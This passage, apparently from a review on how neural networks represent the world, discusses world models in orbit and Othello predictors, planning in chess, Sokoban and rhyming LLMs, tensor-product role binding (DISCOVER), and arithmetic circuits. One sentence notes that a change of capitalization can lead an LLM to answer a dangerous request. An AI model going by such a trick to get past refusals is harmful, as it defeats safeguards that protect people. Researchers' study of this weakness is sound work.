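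In one test, the network's new task was to predict the force on a planet. Newton's law makes the force proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and *r* is the distance between them. After seeing 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. The researchers also trained it on forces from 10,000 other solar systems and had a program search for the formula that best described its answers. For one sample of systems, the formula made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on the distance. Each of the five samples gave a different formula. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a predictor that had direct access to the masses and relative positions.

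Vafa and colleagues found something similar in Othello. When they trained networks to draw the board, the drawings often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the same moves as the real board, so the networks had recovered "enough of" the board to predict what could come next. This is compatible with the linear probe's 99% accuracy, because their test measures what a network relies on when it learns something new. A network could represent the whole board and still learn new tasks more easily from the list of legal moves.

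Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the network's failure with orbits largely to how its data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token. Tokens for neighbouring positions started as unrelated random vectors, so the network had to learn which positions were close together. It learned this only roughly, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate distances, the network had little chance of discovering a law that depends on them.

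Liu and colleagues gave their transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added random noise during training so that it would learn to recover from small errors. When the transformer received the last hundred positions, a linear probe found the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse in its activity almost exactly (*R*² of about 0.998) but the force less precisely (about 0.9). When it received only the last two, the probe found the force more precisely (0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9). The transformer that received a hundred positions resembled Johannes Kepler, who described the shape of orbits before Newton explained them by a force, and it made better long-range predictions.

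The reversal is easy to understand. Over a short interval Δ*t*, the next position is approximately

next position ≈ 2 × (current position) − (previous position) + acceleration × Δ*t*²

A network given only two of a planet's positions still needs the acceleration to predict the next one. The acceleration is the force divided by the planet's mass, so the network has to compute the force in some form. Given a hundred positions, it can instead fit a curve and extend it. Kepler's ellipses are also a world model, but a narrower one, because they can't be used to predict what a spacecraft will do when it fires its engine.

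This is a good reply to the claim that transformers can't learn Newtonian mechanics, but it doesn't fully answer Vafa and colleagues. The new orbits all went around a sun of the same mass, and probes don't show whether the network would use the force in a new task. Both studies also suggest that training a network only to predict well does little to steer it toward the most general model. Explicit training on the state of the world may help. Gupta and Leslie (2025), in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, trained transformers on Rubik's Cubes and found that those also trained to predict the cube's state gained more from later reinforcement learning, especially on hard positions.

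### Plans in chess and Sokoban networks

Planning means choosing a step now because of what it will lead to later. A chess player is planning if she moves a rook to an open file because it will force checkmate two moves later, but not if she does it because it's usually a good idea. The move is the same in both cases, so researchers again have to look at what produced it.

Leela is a chess program whose neural network can suggest a good move in a single forward pass, without trying out variations. The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as one position in its input. Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, gave it tactical puzzles in which the best first move makes sense only because of what follows. By patching in activity from slightly different board positions, they found that activity at the square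 where the player's second move would land had an unusually large effect on the choice of the first move. They also found attention heads that carry information from that square to the square of the first move.

The network therefore uses information about later moves to choose the current one. But Jenner and colleagues traced only one line of play in each puzzle and didn't test whether the network compares alternative lines, as a search algorithm would. They also selected puzzles in which looking ahead was especially useful. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles whose solution appears in the network's earlier layers but not in its final answer. It finds that learned preferences for certain kinds of move can override the look-ahead.

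The evidence is more detailed for Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes through a warehouse onto marked squares. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner can't be moved out, and one wrong push early on can make the level impossible. Researchers trained recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves at every step, by trial and error to play the game, without giving them a model of it or a planning procedure.

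*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports finding a plan in a network's activity that predicted its actions about 50 steps in advance. Altering the plan changed what the network did. At the start of a level, the network sometimes walked in circles. These moves achieved nothing in the game but gave the network more steps of computation, during which the plan became longer and better. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar network that represents the planned routes of boxes at the matching positions on an internal grid.

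Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the procedure in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Several internal maps each represent one direction, and high activity at a square means a box there will move in that direction. The connections between the maps encode how a push changes a box's position, so they contain part of a world model in the predictive sense. The network extends routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and negative activity marks obstacles. Programmers have long written search algorithms that work from both ends, and the network learned something similar from rewards alone.

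### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A language model produces one token at a time, and Anthropic, which develops Claude, reports that its own researchers expected to find Claude writing poetry word by word, without planning ahead. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a broad study of what happens inside the small model Claude 3.5 Haiku, they gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

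Activity that represented "rabbit" was present at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed it, Claude wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. Suppressing it changed the middle of the line as well as the last word, since "like a starving" leads naturally to "rabbit" and "a powerful" to "habit". When the researchers inserted "green", which doesn't rhyme, Claude ended the line with it.

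*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines planning by these two effects. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to choose earlier words that lead up to it. A model that completes "The capital of Texas" may represent "Austin" early, but that isn't backward planning if it would have written "is" next without that representation.

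*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) points out that Anthropic's finding rests on a few examples from one model whose weights aren't public. Several groups have therefore looked for the same behaviour in open models.

### Whether planning grows with scale

Hanna and Ameisen tested the Qwen-3 family on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an" instead of "a", a model must already represent the word that comes next, "accountant". The smallest models, with up to 1.7 billion weights, always chose "a". Medium-sized models did better as their size increased, and the model with 14 billion weights correctly chose "an" more than 80% of the time. Removing the features for "accountant" made models less likely to write "an". Strengthening these features fivefold in models that had failed often corrected the mistake, so the smaller models seem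 to have a weak version of the same mechanism.

Rhyming couplets require looking further ahead, and the Qwen models planned much less when writing them. When the researchers changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models often switched to the new rhyme. But the words leading up to it didn't fit the new rhyme any better than the original words had. Near the end of the second line, the models retrieved the rhyme from the first line. The largest models occasionally planned a short phrase such as "in the night", but not a whole line.

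Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion after testing 23 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They could change a model's rhyme by altering its activity at the end of the first line. They also removed the last word of the second line, hid the first line, and had the model fill in the gap. It supplied a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the line must already have favored that rhyme. They describe this kind of planning as universal, found even in models with a billion weights.

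Part of the disagreement probably comes from where Maar and colleagues intervened. For each model, they used whichever position worked best, either the line break or the last word before it. Changing the activity at that last word, such as "fright", to resemble another word may make the model behave as though it had read a different line, which doesn't require a plan. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested the two positions separately. In the larger models of three families, linear probes could predict the coming rhyme from the line break, and they became more accurate as the models grew. But replacing the activity at the line break had almost no effect in any model except Gemma-3-27B, where it produced the new rhyme up to 63% of the time. Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than twice as large, still relied on the rhyming word itself.

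The missing-word test avoids this problem, but a model could pass it by preparing only the last few words. After "bathed in a golden", for instance, "light" is easy to guess. That would be consistent with the short phrases that Hanna and Ameisen found.

Planning therefore increases with size within a family, though size alone doesn't determine it. Hanna and Ameisen also found no general planner. Choosing an article and preparing a rhyme involve different circuits, and models seem to learn each kind of planning when it becomes useful enough. Pretraining may do little to encourage more planning, because it always supplies the correct text so far. A model that wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" is still given "an" at the next step, so it never has to continue from its mistake. Reinforcement learning makes a model continue from its own words, so it may encourage more planning. The open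 models in these studies are far smaller than the leading models of late 2026, and the experiments don't cover any planning that a model does in writing.

### Partial models and short plans in people

People's world models are also incomplete. In experiments around 1980, the psychologist Michael McCloskey asked students to draw the path of a ball as it leaves a curved tube. Many drew a curve, although the ball would continue in a straight line. The same students could presumably catch a ball, much as the network of Vafa and colleagues could predict orbits while giving absurd forces. The education researcher Andrea diSessa has argued that intuitive physics consists of many small pieces of knowledge, triggered by different situations, rather than one consistent theory. If so, ordinary people resemble the network in failing to apply a single law everywhere. A trained physicist, however, would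 notice that a force can't follow a different law in each sample of solar systems.

The pieces in Lu and colleagues' theorem also describe human competence reasonably well. For example, someone may know exactly how her front door sticks without knowing how its lock works. Nobody could satisfy the original theorem's condition for every possible goal. Richens and colleagues note that people often generalize by quick heuristics or by similarity to past cases, without deliberate planning.

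People also plan only a short way ahead. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud and found that grandmasters didn't look much further ahead than weaker experts. They mainly saw better moves to consider. Like Leela's network, a strong player thus combines a little look-ahead with a great deal of learned preference. But strong players can also deliberately compare several lines of play, which nobody has yet shown Leela's network doing in a single pass. When planning projects, people routinely underestimate how long the work will take.

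People prepare words before saying them, and their speech errors can show how far ahead. The linguist Victoria Fromkin recorded a speaker who meant to say "an eating marathon" and said "a meeting arathon". The "m" from the third word moved to the second, and the article changed to suit it. The speaker must have had the sounds of "marathon" ready before settling on "a" or "an". The larger Qwen models also use an upcoming noun to choose its article, but this one similarity doesn't show that they prepare the rest of a sentence as people do.

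## Variables, roles and rules

A speaker who meant to say "an eating marathon" said "a meeting arathon", moving the "m" to the wrong word. Slips like this suggest that people represent the parts of a phrase separately from their positions. Rules need the same separation. A player can apply "three in a line wins" to pebbles as well as crosses only if the player has something like a variable, a slot that either can fill. Researchers have argued since the 1980s about whether neural networks have such slots.

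### The argument from systematicity

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that ordinary neural networks can't explain human thought. Their argument has three premises:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that dogs chase cats can also think that cats chase dogs.
2. It is systematic because people build thoughts from reusable parts. Both thoughts contain the same parts in different arrangements, so a mind that can build one can build the other.
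3. Ordinary neural networks don't build their representations from parts. A network could have one unit for "dogs chase cats" and another for "cats chase dogs", with nothing in common between them.

Fodor and Pylyshyn contrasted knowing a language with memorizing a phrase book. A tourist who has memorized a phrase book may be able to say that the dog chased the cat without knowing how to say that the cat chased the dog, while a native speaker who can say one can also say the other.

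Under the third premise, a network can still be systematic. An engineer could build one that handles both sentences, but could just as easily build one that handles only the first, so the fact that the brain is a neural network wouldn't explain why people can always handle both. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that the brain is made of neurons. They thought the neurons implement a system of symbols, much as transistors implement a computer program, and that a theory of thought could mostly leave out the neurons.

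This is a universality argument for composable rules, because it would apply to any systematic thinker. Its second premise moves from what a mind can do to how the mind does it, a step that was also a problem for the arguments from probability and computability. A network that had no reusable parts but behaved as systematically as people do would cast doubt on the premise.

### Less systematic people and more systematic networks

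According to Griffiths and colleagues, some critics replied by building specialized networks that were more systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn had thought possible, while others denied that people are as systematic as the first premise requires. The psychologist Fernanda Ferreira found that listeners fairly often name the dog as the biter after hearing "the dog was bitten by the man". They know the words and the grammar, but their expectations about dogs mislead them. People also get lost in nested sentences such as "the rat that the cat that the dog chased bit died". Defenders of symbols can attribute that failure to limited memory, but defenders of neural networks can say the same when a network fails on long inputs.

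Even with new designs such as the transformer, networks trained from scratch on perfectly regular data failed to generalize systematically. Griffiths and colleagues consider the evidence from LLMs more favourable. An LLM can write a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many primes, a combination unlikely to appear in its training data. Even for GPT-2, an early LLM, about 67% of generated sentences had a grammatical structure found nowhere in its training data. However, image generators still sometimes attach a property to the wrong object, and a change of capitalization can lead an LLM to answer a dangerous request that it should refuse.

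Griffiths and colleagues conclude that networks now pass the behavioural tests that psychologists once used as evidence for symbols in the human mind. Either the tests were poor evidence, or the networks contain symbols too. The researchers lean towards the first explanation. They place logic and grammar at Marr's computational level and think neural networks give an increasingly good account of the algorithm. They add that LLMs seem to acquire these abilities only by training on the products of symbolic systems, such as language and computer code. But they leave the second explanation open, and testing it requires knowing what a symbol would look like in a network that contains only lists of numbers.

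### The binding problem

Suppose a network represents *dog* by the vector (1, 0) and *cat* by (0, 1), and represents a sentence by adding the vectors of its words. "Dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" have the same verb, and their nouns add up to (1, 1) in both cases, so the network can't tell the two sentences apart.

Adding vectors for the grammatical roles doesn't help. If *subject* is (1, 0) and *object* is (0, 1), both sentences come to (2, 2). The sum represents a dog, a cat, a subject and an object, but not which animal has which role. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. It also arises in vision, where someone looking at a red square and a blue circle has to connect each colour with the right shape.

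A network could have a separate vector for every pairing of word and role, such as *dog-as-subject*. With 50,000 words and 20 roles, it would need a million vectors, and learning *dog-as-subject* would teach it nothing about *dog-as-object*.

In the late 1980s, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed multiplying the vectors instead. The tensor product, written ⊗, multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other and arranges the results in a matrix. Smolensky called the things that occupy roles fillers, and represented a whole structure as

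sum of (filler ⊗ role)

For "dogs chase cats", this is *dog* ⊗ *subject* + *cat* ⊗ *object*:

| | subject | object |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0 |
| cat | 0 | 1 |

For "cats chase dogs", it is *cat* ⊗ *subject* + *dog* ⊗ *object*:

| | subject | object |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0 | 1 |
| cat | 1 | 0 |

The two sentences now have different codes made from the same four vectors. Multiplying the matrix by the vector for *subject* picks out the first column, which shows who is doing the chasing. The answer is (1, 0), or *dog*, for the first sentence and (0, 1), or *cat*, for the second. This recovers the word without error as long as no role vector is a combination of the others. A network with 50,000 words and 20 roles would need only 50,020 vectors, and a new word could fill any role once it had its own vector.

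A code like this would be hard to recognize inside a real network. Writing the entries of the matrix in a row, then stretching and rotating the resulting vector, preserves the structure. But nobody could see it by looking at the numbers, because each one now depends on several fillers and roles at once.

### Replacing a network's vectors with a formula

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether ordinary networks develop tensor products without anyone building them in. Smolensky is one of the paper's four authors. Their method, which they call DISCOVER, tries to reproduce a network's vectors with the formula

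vector = *W*(sum of filler ⊗ role) + *b*

where *W* and *b* are fixed numbers that do the stretching, rotating and shifting.

The researchers illustrate the method with ten small networks trained to reverse lists of up to six letters. In each network, an encoder turns the list into one vector and a decoder turns the vector into the reversed list. The researchers first guess the roles. They then adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, *W* and *b* until the formula's output is as close as possible to the encoder's. Finally, they feed the formula's vectors to the decoder in place of the encoder's. If the decoder still writes the right list, the formula has captured everything the decoder needs.

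The best roles gave each letter's position from both ends of the list, so that Q in the list Q M Z is first from the left and third from the right. With these roles, the decoders reversed at least 99.98% of new lists correctly in all ten networks. Roles counted only from the right worked nearly as well, which makes sense because the last letter of the list has to come out first, but roles counted only from the left worked badly. When the researchers gave every letter the same role, the formula failed on reversal but did reasonably well on networks trained to put letters in alphabetical order, where the original order doesn't matter.

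McCoy and colleagues repeated the test with four network designs and three tasks, and the two-ended formula averaged at least 97% in every combination. Earlier research found that when people spell, they also represent each letter by its position from both ends of the word. The similarity is suggestive, but two-ended roles can't do worse than one-ended ones, so their success doesn't prove that a network counts from both ends.

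Sutter and colleagues' result, that a complex enough translation can match almost any network to almost any algorithm, is less of a worry here because the formula is rigid. Whatever vectors the researchers choose, it implies, for example, that

"dogs chase cats" − "dogs chase mice" + "foxes chase mice" = "foxes chase cats"

Most conceivable codes would not satisfy this equation. Extra flexibility didn't guarantee success either. The formula did worse with roles based on each letter's neighbours, even though it then had 729 roles to adjust instead of 21.

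### Sentences in seven language models

An LLM has a separate vector for every token at every layer, so it is less obvious which vector might represent a whole sentence. McCoy and colleagues chose the full stop, the first token whose vectors can contain information from the whole sentence. They took the full stop's vectors from seven open LLMs, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and GPT-2, and trained a small transformer to reconstruct the sentence from each vector.

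For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the reconstructions were perfect at every layer examined. They stayed perfect when the researchers replaced the LLM's vector with a formula with three roles (subject, verb and object). The LLM's vector at the full stop therefore carries information about who helped whom, in a form that matches a tensor product.

The results were less clear for sentences with more varied grammar, where roles based on word order worked much better than roles based on grammar. The vector at the full stop therefore seems mainly to encode word order. The small transformer reconstructed more sentences from the formula's vectors than from the real ones it had been trained on. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, an open LLM from OpenAI, it reconstructed 96% from the formula's vectors and 71% from the real ones. McCoy and colleagues take this to mean that the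 LLM contains a noisy version of a symbolic structure, which the formula cleans up.

Like a successful probe, however, these reconstructions don't show that the LLM itself uses the structure.

### Arithmetic, logic, code and grammar

To test that, McCoy and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20b more closely on six tasks in four domains. The model worked out sums such as 7 + −6 × 3, drew conclusions from syllogisms, and predicted the output of short Python programs. In the three language tasks, it turned active sentences into passive ones, past tense into present, and statements into questions.

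The researchers replaced the model's vectors at all 25 layers for every token that varied between problems, and the model then generated its answer from the substitutes. The roles were specific to each task, such as "adjective describing the object" or "second letter of the list called x". With the best set of roles, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the model's normal accuracy on every task. Normal accuracy was 76% on syllogisms, 94% on passives and above 96% on the rest.

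The formula worked best when each token's vector also contained the earlier tokens, each in a role that depended on how it was related to the current token. In "The tall poet helped the spy", for example, "tall" has one role in the vector for "poet", which it describes, and another in the vector for "spy".

McCoy and colleagues then altered single pieces of this structure. In the sum −2 + 3 × −4, they subtracted the vector for 3 in its role and added the vector for 8 in the same role, which should change the model's answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this kind succeeded 97.8% of the time.

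They could also keep the word and change its role. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted *polite* as a description of the object and added *polite* as a description of the subject. The model then behaved as if the sentence were "The polite economists stopped the tourists". In the exercise on tenses, this worked for 98% of adjectives, about 96% of relative clauses and 89% of prepositional phrases. Moving a letter from one Python list to another worked 95% of the time. The average success rate across all 31 kinds of edit was 90%.

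An edit like this might only tell the model that "polite" came earlier in the sentence. To check, the researchers compared two edits that both move an adjective from fifth place to eighth:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

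The movement along the line is the same, but the grammatical change is different. If only position mattered, the edit made for one sentence would work on the other, but with these sentences it almost never did. With relative clauses, a borrowed edit worked up to 61% of the time, so position probably has some influence there.

The researchers could usually change a word by altering only the vectors at that word. Changing its role worked much less well unless they also altered the vectors of later words, so the model appears to spread information about structure across the sentence.

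### New combinations

None of this rules out a phrase book whose entries happen to be well organized. McCoy and colleagues therefore left out some pairings of noun and role when they fitted the formula. For instance, they might leave out every sentence with "scientist" as the subject, but keep sentences with "scientist" in other roles and sentences with other nouns as subjects. They then used the formula to predict the LLM's vectors for the sentences they had left out.

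If an LLM used an unrelated vector for each pairing, the formula would have no basis for these predictions. At best, one could assign the leftover words to the empty roles at random. With three unfamiliar pairings, there are six possible assignments, so this would be right a sixth of the time. The formula did much better than that in nearly all the networks, and in GPT-OSS-20b it did so on every task except arithmetic.

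This is good evidence against Fodor and Pylyshyn's third premise, at least for networks trained like these. The networks represent sentences with reusable parts, although nobody designed them to.

The researchers hid "scientist" as a subject from the formula, but the LLM had read many sentences about what scientists did, so the result doesn't show that networks can handle new combinations themselves. When researchers withhold combinations from a network's own training, it often handles them poorly. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen in which networks learned to convert sentences into representations of their meaning. Networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object.

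McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop orderly vectors only for combinations it has seen. Older language software stored one vector per word, and researchers found that *king* − *man* + *woman* was close to *queen*. But the software learned each vector from examples of that word. If "queen" had been missing from the training text, the equation would have given a sensible prediction that the software had no way to use. A network could likewise have systematic representations without thinking systematically.

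### What the formula leaves out

DISCOVER describes the vectors, not the process that creates them. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that a transformer calculates tensor products. Several rival proposals for binding are special cases of the same formula, so the formula's success doesn't favor one over another.

The researchers also had to supply the roles, and a formula can succeed even if its roles contain distinctions that the network ignores. The tests in four domains used only one LLM and sentences built from templates. A short conventional program could have done all six tasks perfectly, but no such program could do the same for most conversation.

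McCoy and colleagues favour Smolensky's view that networks approximate symbol systems. This puts them between an older camp that hoped to eliminate symbols from theories of the mind and another, including Fodor and Pylyshyn, that expected any successful network to implement symbols exactly. They think departures from exact symbol processing may be useful, since much of language is too irregular for strict rules. *Whither symbols*, which McCoy co-wrote, placed symbols mainly in the description of the problem. The newer results place them in the algorithm as well.

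### Attention heads that work with variables

To find a procedure that uses variables, one has to look at attention. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave LLMs puzzles in which meaningless words follow a rule. After "mip dov mip" and "lut ray lut", the model is given "sen gol" and should answer "sen". The rule is ABA, where A and B can be any words.

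"Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models" describes three kinds of attention head that work in sequence. In the early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the words in each group and mark them as A, B and A. In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads continue the pattern of variables, predicting another A after A and B. In the later layers, retrieval heads look up the word that A stands for in the current group, in this case "sen".

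The middle step resembles the small circuit that predicted C after A B C A B, except that it continues a pattern of variables instead of words. It can therefore give the right answer for words that have never appeared in such a pattern. A composable rule requires this ability, and the step supplies part of the procedure that DISCOVER doesn't address.

Griffiths and colleagues accept this as a form of symbol processing but warn that circuits in LLMs are often brittle. One well-known circuit completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", but stops working when the sentence's grammar changes slightly. So a mechanism that handles ABA may be much narrower than the human ability to learn a new rule and apply it anywhere.

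### Who did what to whom in the brain

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out that critics who deny that LLMs understand language often focus on abilities that are separate from language in people. Working out who did what to whom is closely tied to language, which makes it a fairer basis for comparison. *When word order matters* (Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki, 2025) uses this ability to compare language models with the human brain. Its first author is James Fodor, not the philosopher Jerry Fodor.

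The researchers wrote 108 sentences in six sets. One set began with "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Some variants added details or replaced a word. Others swapped the roles, so that the director brought the cameraman to the equipment. Swapping the roles keeps almost all the same words but greatly changes the meaning.

Thirty people read the sentences in a brain scanner. For each pair of sentences, the researchers measured how similar the brain's responses were and how similar the representations were in several computer models. They then correlated each model's similarities with the brain's. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings of the pairs were identical, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated.

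Across all the sentences, every model agreed with the brain to some extent, mainly because different sets use different words. Within the sets, where structure matters most, these were the average correlations in the brain's language areas:

| Model | Correlation with the brain |
|---|---|
| Average of the word vectors, ignoring order | −0.204 |
| Average result of five transformers | −0.045 |
| Graph of the relations between the words | 0.047 |
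| Separate vectors for each role | 0.070 |

The first figure is negative because the pairs that share the most words are often the ones with swapped roles. A model that ignores word order represents them as nearly identical, but the brain does not. The transformers did better but were still too insensitive to swapping. Their representations of a swapped pair were about as similar as those of a pair in which only one word had changed. The model with separate role vectors did best, as the researchers had predicted before collecting the data.

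The correlations are all weak, and they are harder to interpret because the brain measurements may reflect something other than what people ordinarily regard as meaning. When about 500 other people rated how similar the sentences were in meaning, their ratings had a correlation of almost zero with the brain data within the sets, lower than the role model's. James Fodor and colleagues suggest that the different tasks partly explain this, since the raters compared sentences side by side while the people in the scanner read them one at a time.

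The graph model matched the brain's visual areas best, so the appearance of the sentences may have contributed. But the models kept the same order when the researchers controlled for activity in those areas. The same graphs agreed with the brain under one similarity measure and disagreed under another.

Fairhall had earlier scanned 64 people and obtained a result more favourable to transformers. Sentence vectors from an OpenAI model captured the brain's responses 20–25% better than vectors the model produced from the same words in scrambled order. This fits the newer study, where transformers also did better than a model that ignores word order.

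### Whether the findings conflict

DISCOVER suggests that LLMs bind words to roles, while the brain study suggests that transformers organize sentences differently from people. Both can be true because DISCOVER concerns what information the vectors contain and how it combines, and the brain study concerns which sentences have vectors that are close together.

The tensor product makes the difference easy to see. Suppose the vectors for *dog*, *cat* and *mouse* are all at right angles to one another, and measure similarity from 0 for vectors at right angles to 1 for vectors that point the same way. Leaving out the verb again, the similarity of two sentences depends on the similarity of *subject* and *object*:

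| Compared with "dogs chase cats" | Roles at right angles | Roles with similarity 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| "cats chase dogs" | 0 | 0.9 |
| "dogs chase mice" | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In both columns, a simple calculation recovers exactly who is chasing whom. But swapping the animals changes the code only slightly when the role vectors are similar, and much more when they are perpendicular. DISCOVER would succeed on both codes, because the stretching in *W* can turn one into the other. The measure used in the brain study would distinguish them, and by that measure the transformers resemble the right-hand column more than the brain does.

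James Fodor and colleagues agree that their results don't show that transformers fail to represent roles. Their own study relied on GPT-4 to identify the roles for the model that matched the brain best. When they asked GPT-4 directly how similar the sentences were in meaning, its answers correlated at 0.84 with the human ratings within the sets, a higher correlation than any of the models they compared with the brain achieved. GPT-4 could evidently take roles into account when the question required it.

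The difference in organization could still matter, because when role vectors are similar, a little noise is enough to make a system confuse the subject with the object. Two systems with the same information could therefore make different mistakes. McCoy and colleagues propose fitting their formula to recordings of brain activity, which would test more directly whether people and LLMs bind words to roles in the same way.

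## General algorithms or collections of shortcuts

When McCoy and colleagues changed a 3 to an 8 inside GPT-OSS-20b, the model gave the right answer to the new sum. Their edit showed how the model stores the number, but not how it computes the answer. It could follow one procedure that works for any numbers, or combine many heuristics that each help with some sums. An LLM that relies on such heuristics might be very capable and still lack the common core that Ruthenis expects in every general reasoner.

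### A rule or a stock of tricks

Suppose two schoolchildren, Sara and Omar, can both add two-digit numbers in their heads and rarely make mistakes. Sara adds the ones, carries if necessary, and adds the tens. Omar never learned to carry. He adds 9 by adding 10 and taking away 1, knows the doubles by heart, and is good at estimating how large a sum will be.

A test with two-digit sums won't tell Sara and Omar apart, but Sara can use the same method on much longer numbers, while Omar would need more tricks. They would also make different mistakes if they forgot something. If Sara forgot how to carry, she would go wrong whenever the ones digits add up to ten or more, which happens in 45% of sums. If Omar forgot his trick for nines, he would have trouble only with sums that contain a nine, and another trick might still give him the right answer. Researchers can cause this kind of forgetting in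 a network by disabling some of its components.

The difference is partly one of degree. Sara's method also requires her to remember the sums of single digits, and Omar's trick for nines works on numbers of any size. It is therefore more informative to ask how many cases each part of a method covers and how the parts combine than whether a system has an algorithm at all.

### Ruthenis's tree of modules

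In 2023, Ruthenis suggested that LLMs resemble Omar on an enormous scale. He imagined a prompt that gives a variable the nonsense name "vulpnftj" and the value −1, then asks for the result of a calculation. An LLM can answer correctly although it has almost certainly never seen that name. Ruthenis proposed that training has built a module with empty slots for a name and a value. In his account, this module belongs to a tree, with a module for solving arithmetic equations above it, then one for equations in general, and one for mathematical reasoning near the top. Other trees cover philosophy, physics and literary analysis. To discuss the meaning of life in the voice of Genghis Khan, a model would combine modules from several trees.

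Under this hypothesis, a model can fill a module's slots in new ways, but only training can build a new module. Ruthenis accepts that modules with slots generalize broadly. A model that has mastered a hundred board games may well be able to play another, and a large enough tree might amount to general intelligence, though he considers this an extremely inefficient way to achieve it.

This flexibility makes the hypothesis hard to test from behaviour, since success at a new game may only mean that the game resembled some familiar ones. Ruthenis took the absence of scientific breakthroughs by LLMs as evidence for it, and in *A Bear Case* (2025) he forecast that their abilities were approaching a plateau. LLMs have since proved important new theorems, so the forecast was wrong and that evidence no longer holds. The hypothesis could still be right, because a model might reach a new proof by combining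 known techniques over thousands of written steps. Arithmetic is a good place to look for the mechanism because everyone agrees on what a general procedure for it would have to do.

### Addition as rotation

Five hours after ten o'clock, it is three o'clock. Mathematicians call this modular addition, in which you add the numbers and subtract 12 if the result is more than 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a small transformer that learned the same operation with 113 in place of 12, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorized those but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get almost all the other pairs right too. Researchers call such delayed generalization "grokking."

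The network had learned to add by turning around a circle. It represents each number *a* by the cosine and sine of an angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number. Adding *b* means turning by a further angle *wb*, and the network finds the new position by multiplying the cosines and sines it already has:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

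It then gives every possible answer *c* a score:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

For the right answer, *a* + *b* − *c* is either 0 or 113, so the angle is a whole number of turns and the score is 1, the highest possible. A single circle would not separate the answers well. With *k* = 1, an answer that is off by one still scores 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores from five circles, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

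The evidence for this account is unusually complete. The formula explains 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. Nanda and colleagues also found that the rotation mechanism developed gradually, well before the sudden improvement on new pairs. That improvement came when the training method, which penalizes large weights, removed the memorized answers.

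So training on examples can produce one procedure that covers every case, including cases the network has never seen. But even on a problem this small, two networks can both generalize perfectly and still use different algorithms. Zhong and colleagues found a different procedure, called "Pizza", in some similar networks, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that changing the training settings can be enough to switch a network from one mechanism to another.

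### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

An LLM has to learn addition alongside everything else. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku works out 36 + 59 and found two parallel paths. One combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" to estimate a sum near 92. The other uses a memorized entry for the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

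This method involves no carrying. It gives the right answer if the estimate is less than five away from the true sum. With an estimate of 89, it would give 85. A person who forgot to carry would also get 85, so the same mistake can come from quite different procedures.

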